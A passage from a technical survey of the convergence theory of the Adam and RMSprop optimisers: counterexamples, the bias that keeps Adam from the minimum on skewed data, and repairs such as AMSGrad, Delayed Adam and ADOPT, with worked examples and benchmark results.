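### What other proofs assume

Shi and colleagues had already proved, without assuming bounded gradients, that RMSprop converges to a neighbourhood of the stationary points when β2 exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. They conjectured that a critical β2 separates failure from convergence. Their result also covers Adam, but only with β1 below 10⁻⁷, or almost no momentum, according to a calculation that Zhang and colleagues cite.

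Other proofs for unmodified Adam need assumptions that exclude some or all of the difficulty. According to Zhang and colleagues, De, Mukherjee and Ullah (2018) assumed that all minibatch gradients have the same sign. This rules out the counterexample, because a rare large gradient can't harm the direction of travel if the small gradients point the same way. Real minibatch gradients often differ in sign, and nobody can check the assumption before training.

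Many proofs assume that gradients never exceed some fixed size G. This prevents gradients from growing without limit, but the parameters can still drift to infinity, so the assumption doesn't rule out divergence in advance, as Zhang and colleagues object. Their counterexample shows this if it is modified so that the slopes become constant again to the left of x = −3. No minibatch gradient is then larger than n, and the variance is bounded too. Adam with a small β2 still drifts right forever from x = 1, because the functions are unchanged to the right of x = −3.

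The full gradient stays at 1/n along this path while the parameter moves ever further from the minimum. A theorem that guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of stationary points can still hold for such a function, because the neighbourhood is defined by the size of the gradient, and 1/n is small compared with the minibatch gradients.

*A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (Défossez, Bottou and colleagues, 2022) assumes bounded gradients and allows any β2 between 0 and 1 that is larger than β1. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bound in that paper is proportional to 1/ε, so the default ε of 10⁻⁸ multiplies it by 100 million. A large ε makes the bound useful but brings Adam closer to SGD. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem holds for every ε, including zero. For RMSprop, one part of the analysis in *Convergence rates for the RMSprop optimizer with full control of the hyperparameters*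 (2026) also avoids the 1/ε factor, with constants that hold for every β2 from 0.5 up to 1 and every ε from 0 to 1.

Bounded gradients and a positive ε together keep the effective learning rate between two fixed limits, which other proofs assume directly. These limits are not enough for convergence, because RMSprop fails on the three-step problem even though v stays between fixed limits there.

Several later proofs let the decay rates depend on the planned number of steps, T, with β2 closer to 1 for longer runs. On a fixed problem, a long enough run then has a β2 large enough to overcome Adam's bias. These proofs therefore don't cover a β2 that stays the same however long training continues, which is the case where Adam can fail to converge. Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners rarely choose decay rates based on T, and their own theorem needs a β2 that depends on the problem but not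 on T.

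## Where Adam settles when the data are not symmetric

In most of the counterexamples above, the slopes are the same wherever the parameter is, so nothing stops it from drifting in the wrong direction. In an ordinary problem, the minimum lies inside the parameter's range, and the average gradient grows in size on both sides of it. Adam's bias then pushes the parameter away from the minimum only until the average gradient is large enough to balance the bias, so the parameter settles near the minimum but not at it.

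The simplest such problem is estimating a mean. At each step, we draw a random number X and use the loss (θ − X)², where θ is the parameter. The expected loss is the squared distance from θ to the mean of X plus the variance of X, so it is lowest when θ equals the mean. The gradient at each step is 2(θ − X).

Suppose X is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 1. At θ = 1, the gradient is +2 nine times in ten and −18 once in ten, which averages to zero. SGD with shrinking steps therefore settles at 1. Adam with β1 = β2 = 0 uses only the sign of each gradient. Between 0 and 10, it takes nine steps left for every step right, so it ends at 0, the median.

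*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) generalizes this to training on several machines. If each machine sends only the sign of its gradient and the update follows the majority sign, the parameter moves according to the sign of the median gradient. How large a gradient can remain after long training depends on the gap between the median and the mean. The gap vanishes if the gradients from all machines follow the same symmetric distribution with a single peak.

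The sign rule is an extreme case that the theorems below on Adam do not cover, because they require β2 to be larger than β1². It shows only the direction of Adam's error, away from the rare distant values and towards the bulk of the data. At the usual settings, Adam stops much closer to the mean than the sign rule does.

### The Adam vector field

To find where Adam stops, Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, work out how it moves on average at a frozen point. The calculation has three steps:

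1. Fix θ and imagine an endless history of independent minibatch gradients g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, all computed at θ, with the newest first.
2. Form Adam's two averages from this history: m = (1 − β1)·Σ β1ᵏ·gₖ and v = (1 − β2)·Σ β2ᵏ·gₖ².
3. Average the resulting step over all possible histories: f(θ) = −E[m/(√v + ε)].

The function f is the Adam vector field. Each entry is the average movement of one parameter per step, in units of the step size. The corresponding vector field for SGD is minus the full gradient.

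Freezing θ is reasonable late in a run because the step sizes are so small that θ hardly changes within the window of v. *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* (2026) describes Adam as a fast-slow system for this reason. On a large scale, θ follows the differential equation dθ/dt = f(θ), where time t is the sum of the step sizes so far.

If Adam converges, its limit must be a point where f is zero. Suppose θ converged to a point where f was, for example, −0.01. Once near that point, θ would move left by an average of about 0.01 times the step size at each step. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so θ would keep drifting away, which contradicts convergence.

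Dereich and colleagues state this as the Adam limit theorem. It assumes independent data, β2 > β1², step sizes that shrink gradually enough, and a smooth loss, which need not be convex. It doesn't guarantee that Adam converges.

A zero of f need not be a stationary point, because each gradient is included in the average v whose square root divides it. In the example with θ = 1, β2 = 0.999 and no momentum, the average squared gradient is 36, so √v is about 6. When the gradient is −18, its square of 324 raises v by about 0.8%, which shortens the step by 0.4%. When the gradient is +2, v falls slightly and the step gets about 0.04% longer. The average gradient is zero, but θ still moves left by about 0.0013 times the step size per step, on average.

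### How far the resting point moves

The approximation for random draws in the section on counterexamples also gives the size of the error. Write σ² for the variance of the data and μ₃ for the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the rare distant values lie to the right. With minibatches of M examples, Adam's resting point differs from the mean by about

−(1 − β2) · μ₃/(2Mσ²) · (1 − β1)/(1 − β1·β2)

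For the data in the example, σ² is 9 and μ₃ is 72. With one example per step and no momentum, the error is therefore about −4(1 − β2). Keeping one more order in 1 − β2 gives these resting points, where the correct answer is 1:

| β2 | No momentum | β1 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The expected loss exceeds its minimum of 9 by the square of the distance from 1. At β1 = 0.9, this excess is about 0.02 for β2 = 0.95 and 0.00002 for β2 = 0.999.

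Larger minibatches help because averages of many draws are more symmetric than single draws. The variance of an average of M draws falls as 1/M and its third moment as 1/M², so the ratio of the third moment to the variance falls as 1/M. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, minibatches of 32 reduce the error from about 0.15 to 0.004. If every step uses the whole dataset, the gradient at a given θ is no longer random and the error disappears.

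Dereich and Jentzen prove the 1/M rate for mean estimation with any bounded data, provided the minibatches are large enough and β1 < √β2. Adam then converges with probability 1 to a fixed point whose distance from the mean is at most a constant divided by M.

### The Adam symmetry theorem

Dereich and Jentzen's result limits the error but leaves open when it is exactly zero. Dereich and colleagues answer this for data that take only two values, which can be numbers or points in a space of any dimension. The loss is again the squared distance to the data. Their Adam symmetry theorem, published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, states that Adam converges to the minimiser at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric about their mean.

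Two-valued data are symmetric only if both values are equally likely. Adam therefore settles at the mean for a 50–50 split but not for a 51–49 split. With β2 = 0.999 and one example per step, the approximation above gives an error of about 0.00001 of the distance between the two values.

The theorem holds for every β1 strictly between 0 and 1, every β2 between β1² and 1, and every positive ε. It assumes independent draws and step sizes that shrink to zero slowly enough, such as α/tʳ for any r strictly between 0 and 1. This range includes the usual α/√t but not α/t.

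We shift the data so that their mean is zero, and call the two values p and q. Suppose p is further from zero, and therefore rarer. The momentum in Adam's average step at θ = 0 is a weighted sum of past gradients, so we can consider each gradient separately while holding the others fixed. Weighted by their probabilities, the gradients −2p and −2q cancel before Adam divides them. But because p is further from zero, its gradient makes v larger, and Adam divides it by a larger number. After the division, the weighted contribution from q is therefore larger than the one from p. This is true for every gradient in the history, whatever values the others take, so all the terms have the same sign and the average step f(0) cannot be zero. By the Adam limit theorem, Adam cannot converge to the mean.

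When the data are symmetric and Adam is at their mean, reversing the sign of every gradient in a history gives an equally likely history. The reversal leaves v unchanged and flips the sign of m, so the two steps cancel and f is zero. A zero at the mean doesn't guarantee that Adam goes there, but Dereich and colleagues also prove that f points towards the mean from everywhere else. Within any bounded region, its strength is at least proportional to the distance from the mean. The typical distance then falls in proportion to √αₜ, as it does for SGD.

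Dereich and colleagues prove convergence for all bounded symmetric data, but prove failure only for two-valued data with one example per minibatch. One failing batch size is enough because the theorem requires convergence at every batch size. For data with more than two values, the approximate formula suggests that skewness matters most. Asymmetric data can have μ₃ = 0, and Adam's error should then be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish whether the error is exactly zero.

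The simulations compare asymmetric data, where each value is −1 with probability 1/11 or 0.1 with probability 10/11 and the mean is zero, with symmetric data, where the values are −1 and 1. Adam ran for 600,000 steps with β1 = 0.9, one example per step and step sizes of t^−0.99. The values of β2 ranged from 0.9375 to about 0.998. For the asymmetric data, the approximate formula with its next-order term gives a zero of the vector field at about 0.02 for the smallest β2 and 0.0009 for the largest. The final step size is about 0.000002, so the remaining jitter is small enough for an error of 0.02 to be visible.

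Dereich and colleagues also varied the batch size M from 1 to 6. They conclude that the simulations strongly suggest that an error bound proportional to (1 − β2)/M is the best anyone can prove.

Other runs used data from bell curves with an adjustable skew, which the negative half of the theorem doesn't cover. In the longest runs, Adam took three million steps with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. For the most skewed curve, the approximation predicts that Adam settles about 0.03 from the mean, while the data have a standard deviation of 1.85.

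### What more steps cannot remove

Mean estimation is a special case of strongly convex optimisation. For this wider class, Dereich and colleagues bound the typical distance between Adam and the minimiser by the sum of two terms:

C·(1 − β2)/M + C′·√αₜ

The second term comes from minibatch noise and goes to zero as the step size shrinks. SGD has a similar term, but it has no counterpart to the first term, which does not depend on the number of steps. Below a certain batch size, the proof gives only C/M for the first term, without the factor 1 − β2.

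C is the same for all the decay rates the theorem covers, but C′ can depend on them, so the bound doesn't show how much raising β2 might slow Adam down. The bound also assumes that the data are bounded and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Adam does not guarantee the latter on every strongly convex problem.

Dereich and colleagues use the bound to estimate how small the step size must be before Adam's bias is noticeable above the minibatch noise. With M = 32 and β2 = 0.95, (1 − β2)/M is 1/640. The square root of the step size falls to this level when the step size is 1/409,600, or about 0.0000024.

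This comparison treats C and C′ as equal, but they can differ greatly. In the example with values 10 and 0, with M = 32, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, Adam's resting point is about 0.0043 from the mean, and θ jitters around that point with a standard deviation of about 0.5·√αₜ. The bias is therefore larger than the jitter once the step size is below about 0.00007, a threshold almost 30 times the general estimate.

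The August 2026 paper *Convergence rates for the RMSprop optimizer with full control of the hyperparameters* reaches a similar conclusion for RMSprop, on problems that need not be convex. It bounds how far the expected loss is above its minimum, using three terms:

- a term for the starting point, which shrinks exponentially with the sum of the step sizes
- a term proportional to the current step size
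- a term proportional to (1 − β2)²

On a strongly convex problem, the excess loss is at least proportional to the squared distance from the minimiser. An excess of order (1 − β2)² therefore corresponds to a distance of order 1 − β2, as in the bound for Adam. The paper attributes the last term to an "internal error" of RMSprop and states that it is generally unavoidable. This is consistent with the example, where RMSprop without momentum and with one sample per step has an excess loss of about 16(1 − β2)².

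These rates are sharper than the general guarantee of Zhang and colleagues. Raising β2 from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the long-run bound on the gradient norm a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under their guarantee.

The sharper rate needs stronger assumptions. The excess loss must be at most a constant times the squared gradient, which rules out saddle points and poor local minima in the region the theorem covers. The gradients must also be bounded there, and the rate applies only until the parameters leave the region.

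The theorem's exact condition also implies that each parameter's probability of a zero gradient must be below β2³, which is 0.857 at β2 = 0.95 and 0.997 at β2 = 0.999. At β2 = 0.95, the theorem therefore excludes a parameter that gets no gradient on nine steps out of ten.

The result is useful for the rate it gives, but its constants, though explicit, are too large for a meaningful numerical estimate. The constant multiplying (1 − β2)² contains a factor of 8,192 and the sixth power of the bound on the gradients.

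### Failures with other causes

Adam can also miss the minimum for reasons that have nothing to do with its average of squared gradients.

If the step size doesn't shrink to zero, minibatch noise keeps both Adam and SGD moving. In the example with values 10 and 0, if Adam uses its default decay rates, a constant step size of 0.001 and one example per step, θ jitters around 0.996 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. This jitter is about ten times the bias, so it would hide the bias in any single reading of θ. Averaging θ over many steps should give about 0.996 rather than 1.

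*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that Adam, SGD, AdaGrad, RMSprop and AMSGrad usually fail to reach the lowest possible loss in deep networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The probability of failure approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

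The proof relies on inactive units, which output zero on all the training data because of their random starting values. Their gradient is zero, so their step is zero whatever divisor the optimiser uses. They therefore never change, even though a network that used them could reach a lower loss.

The basic version of the theorem, for SGD, assumes that even the best network of the given size has a positive loss, so it doesn't cover networks that can fit their training data exactly. Do and colleagues stress that their result does not mean that training fails, because the final loss may still be close to the lowest possible value.

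AdamW's weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, so by design AdamW settles at a different point from Adam. Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, study this effect in a model where the step size goes to zero and both averages grow longer at the same rate. In this limit, v becomes the true expected squared gradient, which no single gradient can influence, so Adam's own bias disappears and only weight decay moves the resting point.

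If AdamW comes to rest at a point p in this model, each parameter satisfies

gradient of the full objective + λ·(√v + ε)·p = 0

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. For the data with values 10 and 0 and λ = 0.1, the solution is p ≈ 0.77 with one example per step and p ≈ 0.95 with minibatches of 32. Smaller minibatches give noisier gradients and a larger v. This shrinks the gradient part of each step but not the pull towards zero, so weight decay has more effect. In this example, it moves the resting point much further than Adam's bias does at the default decay rates.

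Wang and Ning also show that AdamW may never settle at a single point. Under their assumptions, it does converge to one for small weight decay λ if the stationary points are isolated and the loss has at most one flat direction (a direction of zero curvature) at each of them. For the case of two flat directions, they construct a smooth, strictly convex loss with a unique minimum, and AdamW keeps moving forever within a bounded region. The expected squared gradient in their example varies with the parameters in a way that keeps turning them within the flat plane. As λ goes to zero, the motion stays ever closer to the minimum, so a small λ limits the error even when AdamW never settles.

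## Changes to the algorithm that restore convergence

The two explanations of Adam's failure led to two repairs, one that gives v a longer memory and one that leaves the current gradient out of v. Methods with a longer memory are guaranteed to converge whatever order the losses come in, but a single huge gradient can slow them for the rest of a run. Leaving out the current gradient avoids this slowdown, but the convergence guarantee then requires randomly drawn minibatches.

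### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad together with their counterexamples. It computes m and v as Adam does, but divides by the root of the largest v so far. Writing u for this maximum, the rule for each parameter is

uₜ = max(uₜ₋₁, vₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ·mₜ / √uₜ

In the three-step problem with C = 3, β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1, v peaks at 8.207 after each large gradient. Once u reaches that value, it stays there, so AMSGrad divides all three gradients by 2.865. The movements are −1.047, +0.349 and +0.349 step sizes, for a drift of −0.349, and x goes to −1. The leftward step is the same as under RMSprop, but the drift reverses because the two rightward steps are shorter than RMSprop's 0.762 and 0.966.

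AMSGrad also corrects the direction when the large gradient is rare. Suppose the gradient is 5,000 once every 4,000 steps and −1 on the rest, with β2 = 0.999. In each cycle, RMSprop moves 48.7 step sizes in the wrong direction, while AMSGrad moves 6.3 in the right direction, half as fast as a method that divides by the true root mean square.

Because u never falls and the step size shrinks, the effective learning rate never rises. Γ is therefore never negative, the assumption that Kingma and Ba's proof needed.

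### The regret bound and its proof

Reddi and colleagues bound AMSGrad's regret by a sum of three terms, two of which grow roughly as √T. For one parameter on an interval of length D, the other term is

D²/(1 − β1)² · Σ β1ₜ·√uₜ/αₜ

where β1ₜ is the momentum rate at step t. Since 1/αₜ grows as √t, a constant momentum rate makes this sum grow as T^1.5. Regret itself can't grow faster than T, so the bound is then useless. If the momentum rate shrinks as β1/t, the sum grows only as √T, and average regret goes to zero. The theorem therefore required decaying momentum, although Reddi and colleagues kept β1 fixed in their experiments.

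*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) points out a gap in the original proof. When the momentum rate changes, the weights in the telescoping sum are √uₜ/(αₜ(1 − β1ₜ)), and they must never decrease. The proof treated all the β1ₜ as equal, but 1/(1 − β1ₜ) falls as momentum decays and can pull the weight down. For example, if β1ₜ = 0.9/t, αₜ = α/√t and u is constant, the weight goes from 10 to 2.57 to 2.47 over the first three steps, in units of √u/α, and rises from then on.

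In this example the fall ends after three steps, so it adds only a constant to the regret bound. Tran and Le proved a corrected theorem with an extra term for the early steps, for momentum that decays either geometrically or as 1/t. They also proposed a variant, AdamX, which adjusts the maximum so that the full weight never falls. Twelve days after their paper appeared in April 2019, Reddi and colleagues posted a revised proof without the gap, but with a larger constant.

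Constant momentum needed a different argument. Alacaoglu, Malitsky and colleagues (2020), in *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms*, showed that the T^1.5 term comes from a crude inequality applied to the old momentum, mₜ₋₁. They avoid it by first rewriting the gradient in terms of successive momentum values:

gₜ(xₜ − x*) = mₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁ − x*) − β1/(1 − β1)·mₜ₋₁(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + 1/(1 − β1)·[mₜ(xₜ − x*) − mₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁ − x*)]

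Summed over the run, the square brackets telescope. The middle term is small because xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is a single step. The first term contains the momentum that produced the step from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ, so the standard argument for one update applies to it directly. If β1² < β2, as at all the usual settings, the result for one parameter is

R(T) ≤ D²·√(T·u_T)/(2α(1 − β1)) + α·√(1 + ln T)·√(g₁² + … + g_T²) / √((1 − β2)(1 − β1²/β2))

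For the three-step problem with C = 3, β1 = 0, β2 = 0.1 and α = 1, this bound implies that AMSGrad's average regret is below 0.014 after a million steps. RMSprop's average regret stays at two thirds.

### AdamNC and other ways to fade out the problem

Reddi and colleagues' other proposal, AdamNC, keeps Adam's update rule but lets the decay rates change. The main example sets β2 to 1 − 1/t at step t. Then

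vₜ = (g₁² + … + gₜ²)/t

so v is the plain average of all squared gradients so far. With step sizes α/√t, the two factors of √t cancel, and the effective learning rate is α/√(g₁² + … + gₜ²), the same as in AdaGrad. AdamNC with this schedule is therefore AdaGrad with momentum, and its bias fades over the run as AdaGrad's does. Alacaoglu and colleagues' proof covers AdamNC with constant β1 too.

According to Heilman and Mohanty, the counterexamples partly motivated two later methods, Yogi and AdaBound. Yogi limits each change in v to (1 − β2)·gₜ², which stops v from falling quickly when gradients become small. AdaBound keeps every effective learning rate between two limits that converge to a single value, so it gradually turns into SGD.

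Raising ε during training has a similar effect to AdaBound. Savarese (2025), in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, proves that Adam's expected squared gradient shrinks as 1/√T on smooth problems with bounded gradients if ε grows as √t and the step size is scaled to match. For every fixed ε, there is a problem on which Adam fails, but a growing ε eventually exceeds the value any given problem requires. As ε grows, Adam gradually loses its separate step sizes for different parameters.

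### What one huge gradient costs

Zhou and colleagues object that AMSGrad and AdamNC keep v large after a large gradient, which slows training. Suppose the gradient at step 10,000 has size 1,000, every other gradient has size 1, and β2 is 0.999 in Adam and AMSGrad. The table shows the factor by which the large gradient shortens later steps.

| Optimiser | Immediately afterwards | 10,000 steps later | A million steps later |
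|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| AMSGrad | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| AdamNC | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

The outlier's effect on step size fades within a few thousand steps in Adam and more slowly in AdamNC, but it is permanent in AMSGrad. At β2 = 0.95, v averages over fewer steps, so one gradient contributes more to it, and AMSGrad's steps become 224 times shorter. If the outlier came from a corrupted example or from a region the parameters have since left, the shorter steps have no benefit.

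AMSGrad must also store u, so it keeps three numbers per parameter (m, v and u) where Adam keeps two.

### Leaving the current gradient out of v

A simple repair is to delay RMSprop's average by one step, dividing gₜ by √vₜ₋₁ instead of √vₜ. If minibatches are independent random draws, vₜ₋₁ does not depend on the current minibatch, so the expected step moves each parameter in the correct direction for any β2, even zero.

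The three-step problem tests whether the order of the gradients matters. With β2 = 0.1 and a one-step delay, the large gradient is scaled with the low v left by the second small gradient, and the first small gradient is scaled with the high v left by the large one. The table gives the movements in units of the step size for C = 3 and C = 1.9. At C = 1.9, the slopes sum to −0.1, so the best point is x = +1.

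| C | Divisor | Large gradient | First small gradient | Second small gradient | Drift | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | √vₜ | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 | left |
| 3 | √vₜ₋₁ | −2.90 | +0.35 | +0.76 | −1.79 | left |
| 1.9 | √vₜ | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.99 | +0.85 | right |
| 1.9 | √vₜ₋₁ | −1.88 | +0.55 | +0.90 | −0.43 | right |

For C = 3, the delay makes x move in the correct direction by giving the large gradient too much weight. At C = 1.9 the small gradients should outweigh the large one, but the delayed method moves x to the wrong end of the interval, while ordinary RMSprop moves it to the correct end. By the same expansion as before, when β2 is close to 1, the delayed method fails if 2 − C is positive but below about ¾(1 − β2). This condition is the mirror image of RMSprop's, so on a fixed cycle the delay reverses the bias without making it smaller.

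The problem disappears when the losses are drawn at random. With C = 1.9 and each of the three losses equally likely, the average gradient is −1/30, and the delayed method moves to the right on average at every β2. It does so even though Γ is still often negative, which supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation over one based on forgetting alone.

Random shuffling makes the order of minibatches less predictable than a fixed cycle, but the draws still aren't independent. A minibatch that hasn't yet appeared in the current pass is more likely to come next, so a rare large gradient tends to arrive when v, the exponential average of squared gradients, is low. The delayed method should therefore keep some of its bias towards large gradients.

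### Momentum brings the dependence back

Delaying v by one step is not enough when the algorithm also uses Adam's momentum, because the average m contains earlier gradients that are also in vₜ₋₁. Three published methods handle this in different ways.

**AdaShift**, from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the last n gradients. It forms m from these alone and updates v only with gradients at least n steps old, so no gradient appears in both. They prove, for the case without momentum, that the expected net update factor is the same for every gradient if v is independent of the current gradient and its distribution doesn't change. For real training, they assume independent minibatches and a loss that hardly changes over n steps. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that a small n leaves little momentum, while a large n makes v out of date. AdaShift also needs memory for n gradients per parameter.

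Savarese, McAllester and colleagues introduced **Delayed Adam** in *Domain-independent Dominance of Adaptive Methods* (2019). It keeps Adam's momentum but divides by √vₜ₋₁ + ε instead of √vₜ + ε, which only requires swapping two lines of code. They prove that the expected squared gradient shrinks as 1/√T on smooth problems with bounded gradients, either without momentum or with momentum that decays as β1/√t. The bound's worst-case constant is proportional to 1/ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ the bound is too loose to be of much numerical use.

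**ADOPT**, from Taniguchi and colleagues, also changes the order of operations. It divides each gradient before adding it to the momentum:

1. Update the momentum: mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ / max(√vₜ₋₁, ε).
2. Move: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ·mₜ.
3. Update the average of squares: vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ².

ADOPT divides each gradient once, before adding it to the momentum, by a v computed only from earlier gradients. Later changes in v can't alter that gradient's weight in the momentum, so the momentum needs neither truncation nor decay.

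Savarese acknowledges in a 2025 thesis that m and v remain dependent in Delayed Adam, but argues that a divisor independent of the current sample is enough. That can't be right in general for fixed β1, because on skewed data an earlier large gradient still enlarges the divisor applied to its own remaining share of the momentum.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested ADOPT's two changes by removing each in turn. In their test problem, on the interval from −1 to 1, the gradient is k² with probability 1/k and −k otherwise, so the average gradient is 1 and the best point is −1. With k = 50, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, removing either change stopped ADOPT from converging. The approximation for random draws from the section on counterexamples, adapted to each version, explains both failures. Adam-type methods move away from the best point when their bias exceeds the average gradient.

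| Version | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.21 | fails |
| Delayed v, Adam's momentum | 1.09 | fails |
| Current v, division before momentum | 1.23 | fails |
| ADOPT | 0 | converges |

The delay alone removes only a tenth of Adam's bias, because at β1 = 0.9 the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the momentum. The rest of the momentum comes from older gradients, which are also in v.

### ADOPT's guarantee

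Taniguchi and colleagues prove that ADOPT converges to stationary points for every β2 below 1, at a rate of 1/√T. They assume that:

- the loss has a lower bound and a gradient that changes smoothly
- each minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, given everything that came before
- the average squared length of the minibatch gradients never exceeds some fixed limit

The rate applies to the smallest value that (E‖∇f‖^(4/3))^(3/2) reaches during the run. This quantity behaves like a squared gradient norm, so the bound on the gradient norm shrinks as T^(−1/4), and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. This is the best possible rate for SGD on such problems. Unlike the corresponding bound for RMSprop, this bound has no leftover term that depends on β2.

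The limit on the average squared gradient is stricter than the usual assumption for SGD, which restricts only the variance. The proofs for AMSGrad on non-convex problems assume an even stricter limit, on every gradient, because u depends on the largest values rather than on averages. Taniguchi and colleagues note that this assumption excludes models trained with Gaussian noise in the gradient, such as diffusion models, because their gradients have no such limit.

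ADOPT is not guaranteed to converge when the losses come in an arbitrary order. On the fixed cycle with C = 1.9 and β2 = 0.1, it goes to the wrong end of the interval. Momentum doesn't help, because averaging the divided gradients leaves their total over a cycle unchanged. At the default decay rates, ADOPT fails on a wider range of these cycles than Adam does, because Adam's momentum cancels most of the difference between the gradients before the division.

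### Tests with a known answer

Taniguchi and colleagues tested Adam, AMSGrad and ADOPT on the problem with gradients k² and −k for k = 10 and k = 50, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 ranging from 0.1 to 0.999. At k = 10, Adam reached −1 only with β2 = 0.999, while AMSGrad and ADOPT reached it quickly at every β2. At k = 50, Adam failed even with β2 = 0.999, as expected from the bias of 1.21, and AMSGrad became much slower than ADOPT.

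AMSGrad is slow because the largest gradient is much larger than the typical one. At k = 50, the root mean square gradient is 357, but the largest gradient is 2,500. When β2 is small, u soon comes close to the square of the largest gradient, so AMSGrad's steps are about one-seventh as long as they would be if the divisor were the root mean square. Since the step size shrinks roughly as 1/√t, covering the same distance takes about 49 times as many steps.

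Savarese and colleagues tested Delayed Adam on a problem whose minimum lies inside the interval from w = 0 to w = 1. The loss is 999w²/2 with probability 0.002 and −w otherwise, so the average gradient is zero at w ≈ 0.5. Without momentum, with β2 = 0.99 and a constant step size of 0.00001, Adam moved towards w = 1, where the average gradient is 1. AMSGrad and Delayed Adam both converged to the minimum. Delayed Adam was considerably faster, which Savarese and colleagues attribute to its ability to increase its effective learning rate.

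### Larger steps and the need for clipping

Removing the current gradient from v also removes a useful limit on the length of each step. Without momentum, RMSprop at β2 = 0.999 cannot take a step longer than about 32 times the step size, because every gradient contributes to its own divisor. In the problem with a gradient of 5,000 once every 4,000 steps, √v has fallen to about 22 when the large gradient arrives, so a method with a delayed divisor moves x by 231 times the step size in one step.

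The danger is greatest at the start of training. Developers often initialise a network's last layer at zero, which can make the first gradients of some other parameters zero or nearly zero. ADOPT then divides the next gradient by ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 0.01 becomes one million.

Taniguchi and colleagues found that this sometimes made ADOPT unstable, so they added a version that clips each divided gradient to a limit before adding it to the momentum. They prove the same 1/√T rate if the limit grows in proportion to t^¼. The limit must grow because clipping, like Adam's divisor, shrinks large gradients more than small ones.

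The clipping limit can grow too slowly to help in practice. In the same problem, the small gradients move x about 80 step sizes to the right per cycle, so x moves left overall only if the clipped large gradient exceeds 80. A limit of exactly t^¼ first exceeds 80 after 41 million steps. Until then, clipped ADOPT drifts in the wrong direction, much as RMSprop does.

### Results on real networks

In experiments they called preliminary, Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did better than Adam at classifying handwritten digits with logistic regression, and considerably better at training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

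Savarese's thesis contains a broader comparison, with each optimiser's step size and ε tuned over a wide grid (441 combinations per method on CIFAR-10). The final image models were large residual networks, and the language model was an LSTM with 1,000 hidden units per layer, trained on newspaper text. Lower values are better in every column.

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10 error, % | CIFAR-100 error, % | ImageNet error, % | Text, bits per character |
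|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.64 | 18.96 | 23.45 | 1.182 |
| AMSGrad | 3.90 | 18.97 | 23.46 | 1.187 |
| AdaShift | 4.08 | 18.88 | out of memory | 1.199 |
| AdaBound | 5.40 | 22.76 | 27.99 | 2.891 |

Adam matched or beat AMSGrad in all four columns, though the differences on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were negligible. AMSGrad was slightly ahead in a further test on image generation. On ImageNet, AdaShift's stored gradients did not fit in GPU memory, even with the batch size halved. The thesis reports preliminary experiments on natural tasks in which the one-step delay made no difference to AvaGrad, a normalised version of Delayed Adam. This suggests that Adam's bias was not holding these networks back, since removing part of it should otherwise have helped.

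ADOPT's results are more favourable. Taniguchi and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with the standard recipe for AdamW and changed only the optimiser. After 300 epochs, accuracy was 81.50% with ADOPT, 81.26% with AdamW and 81.17% with AMSGrad, with uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.04 points. ADOPT's gain of 0.24 points over AdamW is larger than these uncertainties but small.

In the ADOPT paper's GPT-2 experiments, both Adam and ADOPT trained well with 480 sequences per minibatch, and ADOPT was slightly ahead. With 96 sequences, Adam's loss spiked early in training and the run failed, while ADOPT's loss stayed stable. The paper attributes the failure to Adam's bias, which grows with the noise in the gradients.

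That explanation is plausible but untested. The run with 96 sequences used the default settings intended for 480, and a step size that suits large minibatches can be too big for smaller, noisier ones. Repeating the run with a smaller step size, and separately with a larger β2, would show whether the bias was the cause.

An independent benchmark suggests that small minibatches don't by themselves make Adam fail. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW and ADOPT, and trained about 2,900 models in total. For a language model with 124 million parameters, they tuned each method separately and tried two main minibatch sizes:

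- With 32 sequences of 512 tokens, ADOPT beat AdamW in the shortest runs, of 64,000 steps. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second place.
- With 256 sequences, nearly every method beat AdamW in short runs, and ADOPT was among the four leaders in longer ones.

Here ADOPT's lasting advantage appears with larger minibatches, where gradients are less noisy. One would expect the opposite if ADOPT helped mainly by removing Adam's bias. AdEMAMix performed best at both minibatch sizes. It adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW and isn't meant to correct the divisor.

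### Why Adam remained the default

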